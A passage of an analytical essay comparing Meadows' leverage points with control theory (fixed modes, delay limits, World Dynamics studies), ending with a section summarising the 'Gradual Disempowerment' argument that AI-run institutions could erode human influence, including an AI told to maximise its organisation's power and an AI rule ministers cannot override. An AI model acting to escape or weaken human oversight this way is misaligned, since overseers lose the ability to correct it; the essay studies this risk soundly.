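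Kalman's test leaves the choice of rule open, which is not a defect. *Fixed Modes of Decentralized Systems with Arbitrary Information Structure* (Alavian and Rotkowitz, 2014) restates a standard result about which modes that choice can change, where a mode is a pattern of behaviour with its own rate of growth, decay or oscillation. If every input can respond to every measurement, linear rules can change every mode that the inputs can affect and the measurements reveal, and no others. A system that passes the rank test and a matching test for measurements can therefore be given whatever loops its owners want, but someone still has to choose them.

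The result covers only loops that run through the steerer's own inputs. Suppose someone fits the right-hand tub of the earlier pair with a float valve that opens its drain wider as the water rises. This strengthens a balancing loop that the person at the tap doesn't operate. The valve changes $A$ so that the two tubs drain differently, and the rank rises from 1 to 2. If the ministers cannot override an AI agent's rule for deciding claims, that rule is also part of $A$ for them. Even where the rank stays the same, the effort needed to steer may change, because someone who pushes against a strong balancing loop has to outweigh its response.

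One structural method for nonlinear systems does take loops into account. *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts* (2025) explains that steering such a system to a chosen stable pattern requires controlling its feedback vertex set, a set of nodes whose removal would break every loop. It also requires inputs to any unmatched nodes in the network left after that removal. This comes closer to Meadows' interest in loops, but the method uses only their position, not their strength or whether they are balancing or reinforcing. Li doubts that the method suits system dynamics models, where loops pass through auxiliary variables and capped relationships.

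### Growth and delay

Meadows advises people to slow a system's growth if they cannot shorten its delays. A short equation shows when this advice is right. Suppose late claims prompt worried applicants to apply again, so any excess backlog $x$ grows at a rate $a$. Managers clear extra claims in proportion to the excess, but their figures are $d$ weeks old:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

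The gain $k$ has to be larger than $a$, or the response will not keep up with the growth. But if $k$ is too large, the managers keep clearing claims long after the excess is gone, and the backlog swings more and more widely.

The upper limit on $k$ is the gain at which the swings neither grow nor shrink. Substituting a steady oscillation with frequency $\omega$ into the equation gives two conditions, $a = k\cos(\omega d)$ and $\omega = k\sin(\omega d)$. Dividing the second by the first, and writing $\theta$ for $\omega d$, gives

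$$\tan\theta = \frac{\theta}{ad}$$

For $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, $\tan\theta$ is greater than $\theta$, so the equation has a solution in that range only if $1/(ad)$ is greater than 1. The gains that stabilise the backlog lie between $a$ and $a/\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is that solution, so such a gain exists exactly when $ad < 1$.

| Growth per week | Delay | Growth × delay | Gains that work |
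|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 weeks | 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 10% | 12 weeks | 1.2 | None |
| 5% | 12 weeks | 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

In the third row, managers who respond in proportion to the excess will fail however they tune their response. Halving the growth rate solves the problem without changing the reports. This supports Meadows' advice, but halving the delay would work just as well, because only the product of growth rate and delay matters.

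Without growth ($a = 0$), the backlog is stable whenever $kd$ is positive and below $\pi/2$, so managers can compensate for late reports by responding more gently. With a reinforcing loop, they can't rely on this, because a gentle response lets the excess grow.

Better controllers can tolerate longer delays. Engineers often use a PID controller, which responds to the gap's size, its accumulated total and its current trend. *Real and Complex Stabilization* (Ho, Silva and colleagues, 2004) gives a stability condition for PID controllers that amounts to $ad < 2$. At ten per cent growth per week, this raises the longest tolerable delay from 10 weeks to 20. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) reports that no linear controller with fixed settings can do better if it has to cope with every delay from zero up to the maximum. A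 controller that knows the exact delay and growth rate can tolerate longer delays by predicting the current excess from old data, but any error in that data is multiplied by $e^{ad}$ in the prediction, or about 20 for a delay of 30 weeks.

Stability is a low standard, because a system close to the limit may turn out to be unstable if the model is slightly wrong. Casella studied how much delay governments could tolerate in an epidemic if they adjusted restrictions in response to daily test reports. For a reasonable margin of safety, the product of growth rate and delay had to stay below 0.156, which means the delay had to be less than a quarter of the doubling time of cases. If cases double every five days, testing, reporting and deciding can take no more than about 27 hours together.

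No government was close to that in early 2020. Casella fitted a simple model to the outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK. Cases doubled every 4.3 to 5.8 days before the lockdowns took effect, and infections took 9 to 12 days to appear in the reports. Multiplying the growth rate by this delay gives 1.2 to 1.9, even without the two to four days that Casella allows for decisions. An epidemic has more stages than the backlog equation, so the limits of 1 and 2 apply only roughly, but all four countries were well outside the safe range.

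Casella concluded that governments could not reliably let the virus spread at a chosen rate by adjusting restrictions as they went. They could do so only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others, or 1.2 if the delay were halved. Restrictions strong enough to make infections decline could still work, because a declining epidemic doesn't need such precise correction. This strategy is close to Meadows' advice to weaken the reinforcing loop. Because of the delay, though, active cases in the fitted model peaked at eight times the level reported on the day the government acted in Italy, and ten times in France. Casella tuned the model by hand and acknowledged that no theorem extends the limits to every possible policy.

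*Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) reaches a similar result for restrictions that adjust automatically to delayed figures. They keep infections steady only if the delay is shorter than about 1.6 times the average infectious period. This limit is the $\pi/2$ from the case without growth, because the restrictions in this model cancel the growth on average.

Some delays are easier to shorten than Meadows suggests. Nobody can speed up an infection, but much of the delay in detecting infections in 2020 came from waiting until people felt ill enough to seek a test. *Using random testing to manage a safe exit from the COVID-19 lockdown* (2020) proposes testing a random sample of the population every day, which would measure the growth of infections directly and much sooner. It estimates that a country could then attempt to reopen with far more infections, and so spend less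 time in lockdown. Random testing is a new information flow, sixth on Meadows' list, and it helps here by shortening a delay, which is ninth.

### Who sees what

The rank test assumes that one controller chooses all the inputs. In most institutions, different people control different inputs, and each sees only some of the measurements. Wang and Davison (1973) showed in *On the stabilization of decentralized control systems* that this division can make a mode immovable even if the system passes the rank test.

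Suppose wrongful refusals are above their usual level by an amount $x$, and the excess grows by ten per cent a week because the agents learn from their own past decisions. The claims team can change the agents' evidence requirements, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.1\,x + u$$

The office has one stock and an input that acts on it, so it passes the rank test. But the claims team sees only the backlog, and we can suppose it learns nothing about wrongful refusals from that. The appeals tribunal sees the refusals but cannot change the requirements, and its figures never reach the claims team. So no rule the team could follow would change the growth rate of ten per cent a week. If the tribunal starts sending its figures, the team can set $u = -0.3x$, and the excess shrinks by 20 per cent a week.

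Engineers call such a growth rate a decentralised fixed mode. It is an eigenvalue of $A + BKC$ that stays the same for every matrix $K$ with zeros wherever a decision-maker doesn't receive a measurement. Wang and Davison proved that local controllers can stabilise a system exactly when all its fixed modes decay.

If a mode is fixed for controllers that respond only to current measurements, it is also fixed for linear controllers that use all their past measurements. The claims team could study years of backlog figures and still not affect the growth of wrongful refusals. Alavian and Rotkowitz found that the original argument proved this for one controller with memory but only asserted it for any number. They supplied the missing steps and extended the result to any pattern of which controllers see which measurements.

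More flexible controllers can sometimes move a mode that is fixed for linear ones. Alavian and Rotkowitz mention controllers that are nonlinear or vary over time, and *Stabilization of Decentralized Control Systems* (Gong and Aldeen, 1997) derives a condition for general decentralised feedback. For instance, one team might pass information to another through the system itself, by varying its actions in a pattern that the other can detect in its own measurements. This requires a route from the first team's actions to the second team's measurements. The claims team and the tribunal have no such route, so only a new report would help.

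Fixed modes are the best formal support for Meadows' view of information. In her example of homes with basement meters, the households controlled the lights and the electricity company read the meters, but neither could do both. Moving the meter to where households can see it completes the loop without changing prices, equipment or anything else in $A$ and $B$. The theory also gives a reason to expect less from information that people could already get, such as the extra graphs in the Hanoi electricity app. But the theory covers only what a loop could do, and people who see the meter may still ignore it.

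### Rules, goals and paradigms

Rules are easiest to express in control theory when they limit the inputs. Suppose the excess backlog grows by ten per cent a week and a staffing rule lets the office clear at most 200 extra claims a week. If the excess passes 2,000, it grows by more than 200 claims a week, and no policy within the rule can reduce it. Halving the growth rate or doubling the staffing limit would raise this threshold to 4,000, although the office passes the rank test in all three cases.

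Saberi, Stoorvogel and Sannuti (2004), in *Decentralized control with input saturation*, study systems in which inputs are limited and information is divided among local controllers. These controllers can stabilise a system from any starting point only if all its fixed modes decay and none of its modes grows exponentially when left alone. If a mode does grow exponentially, the input limits determine how far the system can drift before it can no longer recover.

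Other rules fit less well. A rule that pays caseworkers for each decision changes how they respond to a backlog, so it belongs in $A$. A rule about who may see a file belongs with the information flows. Meadows groups these rules together because a legislature can change all of them, and control theory has no category for things a legislature can change.

Goals divide more clearly into two formal terms. The reference value $r$ is the goal of a single loop, while a cost function defines the quantity the whole controller should keep small, for example the squared backlog plus a weight times the squared number of wrongful refusals. If the weight is zero, an office that refuses claims quickly scores well even when the refusals are wrongful. Raising the weight can change the best response to every measurement at once, which formalises Meadows' distinction between small goals and the goal of an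 entire system. The rank test gives the same result for every cost function. Meadows' point that a system may have a goal its members don't recognise is harder to formalise, because many different cost functions can produce the same behaviour.

Self-organisation is also hard to express in control theory. An engineer can let $A$ change over time, or include spare states for structures that might appear later, but either method requires a list of the possible structures. Meadows values self-organisation because it produces responses that nobody has listed, as an immune system does.

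Paradigms correspond to the choice of variables and boundary, which a modeller makes before testing anything. A wider boundary that included the people who moved away might have reversed Forrester's conclusion about demolishing slum housing. But a model's boundary reflects the modeller's paradigm, whereas Meadows was writing mainly about the shared beliefs of the people inside the system. A modeller could represent one of those beliefs, such as the level of taxation people consider fair, as a stock. It would be one more state, with its own links and time constant, and nothing in the equations would place it above the others.

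The power to transcend paradigms has no counterpart in control theory. A modeller could write several models and a rule for switching between them, but together these would form one larger model with its own boundary. Meadows meant the ability to step outside any such model, which no variable inside the model can represent.

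## What do formal methods find when they search a model for leverage points?

Forrester's *World Dynamics* model is a good test case because researchers have searched it for leverage points since 1972, using very different methods. Calculations that use the model's numbers mostly identify capital investment, which is close to Forrester's own answer. Methods that use only the links between its variables are less decisive, and one gives the Earth's land area the same score as the rate of investment.

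### Capital drives the model

The model has five stocks: population, capital, the share of capital used in agriculture, pollution and natural resources. It runs from 1900 to 2100. Population and capital grow until well after 1970, then fall as natural resources run down, since the model includes no recycling or substitutes. According to Meadows, Forrester concluded that the leverage point was population and economic growth.

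In 1972 Dutch control engineers, including Thissen, formed a project group called Global Dynamics to study the model. *Multilevel Computer Model of World Development System* (Mesarovic and Pestel, 1974) reprinted the group's first two progress reports. The group linearised the model around its 1970 state and found that capital was the only stock whose feedback on its own growth was, on balance, reinforcing. Population had balancing feedback, and grew because it followed the growth of production after a lag.

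A simplified version of the model by de Jong and Dercksen, who worked on the project at Eindhoven, helps to explain this. Write $P$ for population, $C$ for capital and $\nu$ for the natural resources that remain, as a fraction of the 1970 amount. The material standard of living is $M = \nu C/P$, and yearly investment is proportional to $PM$. With Forrester's investment coefficient of 0.05, and a fortieth of all capital wearing out each year,

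$$\frac{dC}{dt} = 0.05\,PM - 0.025\,C = (0.05\,\nu - 0.025)\,C$$

Population cancels out because more people means more investors, but each has proportionally less to invest. Capital grows by 2.5 per cent a year at the 1970 level of resources, and stops growing when half of those resources are gone. The cancellation is not exact in Forrester's original model, but the group found that adding or removing a billion people in 1970 hardly affected capital or resources.

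The group then held capital constant from 1970 onwards in the original model. Population soon levelled off and pollution stayed low, although the Club of Rome, for which Forrester had built the model, maintained that no single measure in one sector would be enough. Stopping growth was a powerful intervention in the direction Forrester recommended, but population levelled off mainly because the death rate rose, as more people had to share a fixed output.

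These results support Forrester's answer about the economy more than his answer about population. They also apply only to his model. When the group ran the model backwards from 1900, it gave a population of 3.7 billion in 1880, more than in 1970. The group offered this partly as a joke, since Forrester hadn't designed the model to reconstruct the past, but it is a good reason not to assume that the model's leverage points would work in the real world.

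### From coefficients to policies

The Dutch engineers objected that Forrester sometimes treated a change in a coefficient as if it were a policy. In one of his experiments, the world cuts its use of natural resources by 75 per cent from 1970, and living standards rise sharply. This is unsurprising, because the model assigns no cost to the cut. The group called such results "counterrealistic rather than counterintuitive".

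Changing one coefficient at a time shows how sensitive the model is to each one. Finding a lever also requires knowing who could change the coefficient and what they would have to give up to do it.

In *Optimization Techniques Applied to the Forrester Model of the World*, Burns and Malone (1974) used coefficients as inputs and let them vary within limits. They used parameter optimisation to look for the best fixed values and the calculus of variations to look for the best path over time. They suggested that the results could also help judge whether the model was valid and useful.

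The Dutch group chose inputs that had costs. Its imaginary world government divided all non-agricultural output among birth control, reinvestment, pollution control, resource conservation and consumption. Spending on these measures had diminishing returns, except for reinvestment. In de Jong and Dercksen's version, spending a share $u$ of output on conservation multiplies resource use by $e^{-3.5u}$. The 75 per cent cut in resource use that was free in Forrester's experiment would therefore take about 40 per cent of output. The figure of 3.5 was an assumption, but such a cut would be expensive with any plausible figure.

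The government's aim was to maximise the quality of life multiplied by the number of people, added up from 1970 to 2100, with extra terms for the population, pollution and resources at the end. For a simplified model, the group obtained roughly this policy:

| Use of output | Best policy found in 1972 |
|---|---|
| Reinvestment | The highest level allowed until about 1985, then mostly the lowest |
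| Birth control | About 5% at first, falling quickly, steady from about 1990 to 2060, then close to zero |
| Pollution control | Nothing extra until 1995, rising to about 8% by 2080 |
| Conserving resources | About a fifth until after 2050 |

Population stayed at four to five billion, and the standard of living was considerably higher than without the policy. At first, though, only about half of output was left for consumption and other purposes.

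For the first fifteen years this policy speeds up the growth of capital, the opposite of Forrester's advice, and afterwards it slows that growth. The right direction to push a leverage point can therefore change over time, even when the goal and the model stay the same, and a list of places to intervene can't show when to switch direction.

Limits the engineers set beforehand also largely determined how much the world invested under this policy. De Jong and Dercksen allowed reinvestment to vary only between 19.8 and 24.2 per cent of output, to keep the calculation from producing unrealistic values. Because of how reinvestment enters the equations, the best choice jumps between the highest and lowest values allowed.

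They found a more serious problem when they compared their simplified model with the complete one. The two behaved similarly in the standard run but had different optimal policies. In the simplified model, the death rate is proportional to 2.6 minus 1.6 times consumption, measured relative to its 1970 level. When consumption exceeds 1.625 times that level, the death rate becomes negative and deaths add people to the population. This never mattered in the standard run, but it strongly affected the optimum. In the complete model, the best policies raised the material standard of living to about twelve times its 1970 level, and nobody had any evidence about how births or deaths would respond at that level.

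Optimisation makes errors of this kind more dangerous because it searches for the conditions that score best, even if the equations are wrong under those conditions. Optimising a model that reproduces the past well may therefore still produce a bad policy.

Reggiani (1976), in *Comments on "On Optimization Techniques Applied to the Forrester Model of the World"*, questioned whether Burns and Malone's goal was valid. The Dutch goal is also open to question because it multiplies quality of life by population, which makes ten billion people with a quality of life of 0.5 as good as five billion with a quality of life of 1. A government that cared about the average person would leave out the multiplication and might choose a different policy.

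In *World Dynamics*, Olsder and Strijbos (1974) used dynamic programming, which breaks a long plan into a series of shorter decisions, and set limits on the stocks as well as on the inputs. In *Modern Nonlinear Optimization Techniques for Optimal Control of System Dynamics Models*, Vierhaus, Fügenschuh and colleagues point out that existing system dynamics software still uses methods from the 1960s.

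### Driver nodes in the world model

Schoenenberger and Tanase asked which variables in the model someone would need to feed inputs into to control all of them. They left out Forrester's lookup tables, which store the nonlinear relationships, and turned the rest into a network of 64 variables and 93 links. Controlling this network requires inputs to at least 34 variables, called driver nodes, or 53 per cent of the total. Many different sets of 34 would work, so they classified each variable by whether it belongs to all of these sets, some or none.

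| Is it a driver node? | Variables | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 20 | All the parameters |
| In some sets | 18 | Nearly all multipliers, such as the effect of food on births |
| Never | 26 | All the stocks and flows, and some other calculated variables |

The first group is a poor list of policies because governments can't change at least six of its 20 parameters. Five are starting values, such as the population in 1900, and the sixth is the world's land area.

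Schoenenberger and Tanase also calculated each variable's control centrality, expressed as a share of the 64 directions in which the network can move. The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.44. The highest score means that one variable could steer the network in 28 independent directions, but the model has only five stocks. Most of those directions appear because the calculation treats auxiliary variables as stocks, the error Li warned about.

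Seven variables had the top score. Five were parameters: the normal rates of capital investment, capital depreciation and resource use, land area, and normal population density. The other two were multipliers that affect investment and resource use. The four variables with the lowest scores were quality of life, its normal value, and the effects of pollution and crowding on it.

To test the scores, Schoenenberger and Tanase picked four of the top seven parameters at random and raised each by 10 per cent in a separate simulation. They did the same with the bottom four, then visually compared the curves of the five stocks with those of the standard run. Raising the high-scoring parameters clearly changed the stocks, while raising the low-scoring ones had no visible effect. Increasing the normal rate of capital investment changed the shape of the population curve from a peak followed by decline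 to an oscillation that gradually faded.

This is weaker support than it appears. The low-scoring variables could not have affected the stocks, even if raised by 1,000 per cent, because the model has no link from the quality of life to anything else. Anyone could see this from the diagram. The test included none of the other 53 variables, which all scored between 0.38 and 0.42. It therefore shows that variables with a route to the stocks affect them more than variables without one, but not that a variable scoring 0.44 is a better leverage point than one scoring 0.38.

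Judging the curves by eye causes difficulties too. The Dutch Global Dynamics group had reported that changing coefficients by less than 20 per cent did not alter the general behaviour of population, capital, pollution or resources, but Schoenenberger and Tanase saw a change of shape at 10 per cent. The Dutch group ran a simplified model from 1970, which might explain the difference, but the two groups may also have differed on what counts as a new shape.

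Quality of life, the variable people care about most, also scores low. It has no effect on the rest of the model because Forrester made it an indicator of how well the world is doing. The Dutch engineers put it at the centre of their goal. A search that ranks variables by their influence on other variables will tend to put such indicators last, however important they are.

Schoenenberger and Tanase proposed their method only as a first screening of complex models and acknowledged that the necessary changes might be too large to carry out. *Structural Analysis of System Dynamics Models* (2021) presents a broader set of methods for finding candidate policy parameters. These methods seemed most useful for complex models such as Forrester's and less suitable for simple ones.

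### Why parameters come first here and last for Meadows

Meadows ranks parameters as the least effective leverage points, yet all 20 parameters in the world model are compulsory driver nodes. This doesn't contradict her ranking, because a driver node need not be powerful. Parameters are compulsory driver nodes because nothing inside the model sets them, so they can only be controlled from outside. The normal value of the quality of life, for example, is a compulsory driver node with one of the lowest control centrality scores.

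The rate of capital investment is different because it is part of a reinforcing loop, in which capital produces output and some of the output becomes new capital. Meadows makes an exception for such parameters when they enter a critical range. The world model has such a range, and de Jong and Dercksen's simplified equations show where it comes from.

Measure population, capital and pollution $L$ in multiples of their 1970 levels. Each year, the economy generates $2C - P$ units of pollution and nature absorbs

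$$\frac{L}{0.8333 + 0.1667\,L}$$

Absorption rises with pollution but never exceeds six units a year. Pollution therefore grows without limit if $2C - P$ stays above six, which means $C$ stays above $3 + P/2$, where $C$ is capital and $P$ is population, both relative to their 1970 levels. For the original model, Mesarovic and Pestel report the rule of thumb $C = 2 + P/2$. Under that rule, with population 20 per cent above its 1970 level, pollution gets out of control when capital passes 2.6 times its 1970 level.

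In Forrester's standard run, pollution peaks at about six times its 1970 level. Raising the investment coefficient from 0.05 to 0.06 in 1970 takes the peak to nearly 40 times that level. Doubling the initial stock of natural resources, a larger buffer in Meadows' terms, also causes a pollution crisis because it lets capital grow for longer.

Meadows argued that critical ranges are rare, and said she could drive this model into chaos only with absurdly fast growth. But chaos is an extreme standard. A 20 per cent change in one parameter turned a pollution problem into a catastrophe, so at least one critical range is quite near the model's normal settings.

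### Measuring the effect of one per cent

Eigenvalue elasticity can help find parameters like this. Eigenvalues are the rates at which a linear system grows, decays or oscillates. Nathan Forrester (1983), in *Eigenvalue Analysis of Dominant Feedback Loops*, proposed calculating the percentage change in each rate when the gain of a loop rises by one per cent. Analysts can do the same for parameters, then rank the loops or parameters by how strongly they affect each pattern of behaviour.

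The earlier bank account, with a reinforcing loop of interest at rate $g$ and a balancing loop of spending at rate $d$, is a simple example:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (g - d)\,x$$

With $g = 0.05$ and $d = 0.04$, as before, its one eigenvalue, the growth rate $g - d$, is 0.01. A one per cent rise in $g$, to 0.0505, raises the growth rate to 0.0105, an increase of 5 per cent. The elasticity of the growth rate with respect to $g$ is therefore 5. A one per cent rise in $d$ lowers the growth rate by 4 per cent, so its elasticity with respect to $d$ is $-4$.

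In general, the first elasticity is $g/(g-d)$. With $d$ at 0.04, it is 2 when $g$ is 0.08 and 41 when $g$ is 0.041, and it grows without bound as $g$ approaches $d$. A large elasticity can therefore be a sign that a parameter is close to the point where growth turns into decline. This makes Meadows' critical range precise, at least for changes of this kind.

In the simplified capital equation, the growth rate is $0.05\nu - 0.025$, where $\nu$ is the fraction of 1970 resources remaining. If resources are treated as fixed for the moment, the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to the investment coefficient is 2 at the 1970 level of resources and 3 when a quarter of them are gone. It keeps rising as the remaining resources approach half, so the investment coefficient gains leverage as capital nears its turning point.

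Elasticities can also distinguish how fast swings fade from how often they occur. In the example of the bathtub with the slow gauge, the water level swings about once every 29 minutes, and the swings fade over time. A gauge that is one per cent faster makes the swings fade one per cent faster. If the person responds one per cent more strongly to the gap, the swings fade no faster but become about 0.7 per cent more frequent. Improving the gauge is therefore the better way to reach a steady level sooner.

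An eigenvalue shows how fast a pattern grows or fades, but not how large it is to begin with. Analysts use decomposition weights for that. Suppose the benefits office's excess backlog after $t$ weeks is

$$990\,e^{-0.5t} + 10\,e^{0.05t}$$

The two terms have weights of 990 and 10. At first the backlog falls steeply, and managers may think they have solved the problem. But the small second term is growing, and reaches 1,000 claims after about 92 weeks. Halving its weight delays this by 14 weeks, while halving its growth rate delays it by 92. An analyst who looked only at eigenvalues would know that the backlog would eventually grow again, but couldn't work out when.

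*A Comprehensive Eigenvalue Analysis of System Dynamics Models* (Saleh, Davidsen and Bayoumi) derives a formula for linear models that relates the behaviour of every stock to all the parameters. *A comprehensive analytical approach for policy analysis of system dynamics models* (Saleh, Oliva and colleagues, 2010) first linearises the model, so that the same kind of analysis can apply to nonlinear models. *Refinements on eigenvalue elasticity analysis* (Naumov and Oliva, 2018) aims to make the results for decomposition weights easier to interpret.

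Kampmann and Oliva (2006), in *Loop Eigenvalue Elasticity Analysis*, applied the loop version to three models and concluded that its usefulness depends on the character of the model. The Dutch study of the world model used eigenvalues but not elasticities. Its linearised model followed the standard run reasonably well into the twenty-first century and led the group to recognise the importance of capital. But pollution adjusts within a year or two near 1970, so a linear analysis there makes it look like a minor, quickly fading disturbance. The threshold beyond which pollution takes over depends on the nonlinear part of the model, which linearising removes.

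### Controlling enough variables to cut every loop

Feedback-vertex control doesn't require a linear model. It selects enough variables to break every loop and forces them to follow the course they would take in a chosen stable pattern. The remaining variables have no loops among them, so each responds only to what comes before it in the chain. If each one settles down when its inputs are steady, they all end up in the chosen pattern too.

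In a stock-and-flow model, every loop passes through at least one stock, so the world model's five stocks are enough to break every loop. A smaller set would leave some loops intact, because each stock has a loop of its own. For example, capital determines depreciation, which reduces capital. An analyst could replace natural resources in the set with their usage rate, since every loop through resources also passes through that rate. This result is almost the reverse of the driver-node analysis, in which stocks never need an input of their own.

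Forcing these variables would be very hard. A government could perhaps ration resource use, but it can't simply set the world's population or its level of pollution. The method would also achieve little, because it can only move a system into a stable pattern the system already has. In Forrester's model, resources run out and capital eventually falls towards zero whatever happens in between. Reaching a better long-run pattern would require changing the model's structure, such as by adding recycling.

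### Maps drawn by the people involved

All the quantitative methods need a working model, but many organisations have only a diagram. The simplest way to search a diagram is to calculate centrality measures, which rank variables by their position. Degree centrality counts a variable's links, and betweenness centrality counts how often the variable lies on the shortest route between two others. Schoenenberger and Tanase cite a 2014 paper by Schoenenberger and Schenker-Wicki as a first attempt to apply such measures to a system dynamics model.

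The world model shows how counting links can mislead. Population acts on capital and resources in three ways, so it looks important to both. But the Dutch group found that the three effects almost cancel out. Counting links doesn't reveal this, because the count doesn't include whether each effect is positive or negative, or how strong it is.

Fuzzy cognitive maps include rough strengths. People who know a system draw its variables and links, and give each link a number between $-1$ and 1. An analyst gives every variable a starting value and updates them all repeatedly:

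$$x_i^{\text{new}} = f\!\left(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j\right)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from variable $j$ to variable $i$, and $f$ keeps the result within a fixed range. Suppose caseworkers give the link from audits to errors caught a weight of 0.6, and the link from audits to time for appeals a weight of $-0.6$. If errors caught and time for appeals each affect wrongful refusals with a weight of $-0.5$, audits have an effect of $-0.3$ through the first route and $+0.3$ through the second. For small changes, the two effects cancel and more audits would not change wrongful refusals, though a count of links would make audits look influential.

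Penn and colleagues (2017) combined such a map with a search for control nodes to study the development of a bio-based economy in England's Humber region. Schoenenberger and Tanase cite this work among the studies that led them to try network controllability on system dynamics. The combination makes practical sense because a network usually has many minimum driver sets, and local people may know which of them they could influence.

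The numbers in a fuzzy map are still opinions. Its steps also don't represent a fixed length of time, so it can't show that audits catch errors within a week while longer waits for appeals build up over months. Local people may leave out a link that none of them has noticed, and calculations on the map can't reveal it.

### Replanning as new figures arrive

The optimal policies of the 1970s were schedules covering more than a century. Nobody would expect a government to follow such a schedule to the end regardless of events. In model predictive control, a controller instead uses a model to find the best plan over a limited period, carries out only the first step, measures what happened, and plans again.

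Suppose the benefits office has a backlog of 6,000 claims and wants to reduce it to 3,000 in ten weeks. In its model, 1,000 new claims arrive each week, so it plans to decide 1,300 a week. In fact, 1,100 arrive. If the office sticks to its plan, the backlog is still 4,000 after ten weeks. If it measures the backlog every week and plans again, still assuming 1,000 arrivals, the backlog falls to 3,100, missing the target only by the 100 unexpected claims from the last week. But the office has to decide nearly 1,600 claims in the last week. If its staff and agents could manage only 1,400, it would need to include that limit in its planning from the start.

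In its 1972 reports in Mesarovic and Pestel, the Global Dynamics group argued that comparing actual developments with the desired ones makes policy less sensitive to wrong estimates and unforeseen events, and allows more gradual corrections. The group's own controls were simpler rules that responded to departures from a target. In one experiment, the rules took effect in 1980, 1990 or 2000, with the 1970 situation as the target. Starting later changed the paths of the stocks fairly little but required much harsher corrections.

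Replanning doesn't fix a model that has the direction of an effect wrong. If the model predicts that stricter document checks reduce wrongful refusals when they actually increase them, the controller will respond to each new measurement by tightening the checks further. Every week it will repeat the mistake Forrester described, pushing in the wrong direction, unless someone also uses the measurements to correct the model.

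### What each method needs to know

| Method | What someone has to know | What the method provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality measures | Which variables affect which | A ranking by position | Direction, strength and delay |
| Fuzzy cognitive maps | The links and people's estimates of their strength | A rough direction of change | Timing, and whether the estimates are right |
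| Driver nodes and control centrality | The links, and which variables are stocks | Where full control needs inputs | How much effort control takes |
| Feedback-vertex control | The links and the course of a chosen stable pattern | Which variables to force | How anyone could force them |
| Eigenvalue elasticity | All the equations and numbers | The effect of small changes in each loop or parameter | Large changes, and what they cost |
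| Optimal control | The equations, inputs, costs, limits and a goal | A complete schedule | What to do when the model is wrong |
| Model predictive control | The same, plus regular measurements | The next step, which it keeps revising | Whether effects run in the direction the model assumes |

Only the last two methods require the analyst to state a goal. An analyst without the resources to build a full model straight away could start with a structural screening, as Schoenenberger and Tanase suggest. In the world model, that screening puts quality of life at the bottom of the list. If the analyst then dropped the low-scoring variables to save work, they would remove the goal before reaching the methods that require one.

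## How does each framework cope when AI systems make most of the decisions?

AI systems that run an institution may react to the people who steer it, whereas nothing in Forrester's world model reacts to the analyst searching it for places to intervene. The people steering the institution may also ask AI what to do. This is a problem for both Meadows' ranking and Kalman's rank test, because both assume that whoever decides where to intervene can judge independently. Meadows' ranking copes better in one respect, because it draws attention to goals, which matter more when an AI system pursues them forcefully.

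### Formal authority and real influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the institutions need them, so an institution that treats people badly enough damages itself. About 60 per cent of US output goes to pay for labour, most governments rely heavily on taxes from their citizens, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders.

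A government's need for its citizens' work creates what system dynamics calls a balancing loop, which nobody had to design. The loop weakens if AI does the work, because a government funded by taxes on AI profits loses little when its citizens are badly educated or unhappy. Elections can continue and ministers can still sign laws, but if AI systems advise ministers on which laws to pass, draft the text and interpret it afterwards, democratic processes may "persist formally but become less meaningful".

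Some historical evidence comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but incomplete. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, but it still taxes its citizens heavily, so it doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing them.

Correcting one institution can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them. A reformer who looked only at household income would count this policy as a success.

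Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting the problem by measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. They suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation. Faster democratic processes, better forecasting tools and AI delegates that argue for people's interests could strengthen human influence. They also call for research into how a whole society of people and AI systems can keep serving people. Most of these proposals fall under information flows and rules on Meadows' list, while the research concerns the goal of the entire system.

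Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the remedies have limits. Human oversight can slow an organisation down, and the greater the burden, the more the organisation gains by evading it. A country that accepts the burden may fall behind one that doesn't. They therefore expect restrictions on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

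### Would people with loyal AI advisers let this happen?

Critics object that this argument underrates self-interest. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, shareholders, board members and ministers could ask their own AI advisers whether a proposed change would reduce their power, and reject it if it would. They wouldn't have to cooperate, because each would only be protecting their own position. Some people might lose power to others, but people as a whole would not lose it to institutions that nobody controls.

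Defenders of the argument reply that such caution is a disadvantage in competition. Suppose one organisation tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible, while a rival adds the condition that its human leaders must stay in charge. The first AI has more options, so its organisation should win, even though both AIs obey their instructions. Defenders also doubt that leaders really direct the institutions they head. For example, the British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it.

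The example of the king shows that formal authority can outlast influence, but it doesn't show that rulers lose influence without noticing. English kings fought to keep their power. Parliament's supporters beheaded one in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688.

How much competition matters depends on how much staying in charge slows an organisation's growth. Suppose the two organisations start at the same size, and the condition reduces the second one's growth from 10 per cent a year to 8. After 20 years, it still has 41 per cent of their combined size. Leaders who insisted on approving every decision would probably slow growth much more than that, but leaders who only set the objectives, and could replace the AI, might slow it very little. The objection is therefore more convincing about control over goals than about control over daily decisions.

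### An AI manager that holds a target

A small model can illustrate how people might keep their authority and lose their influence. The numbers are invented. Let $x$ be the number of claims that the benefits office approves each week, in hundreds above the usual level. Ministers, claimants and newspapers press the office to approve more, and $u$ is the strength of that pressure. An AI manager tries to hold approvals at a target $r$:

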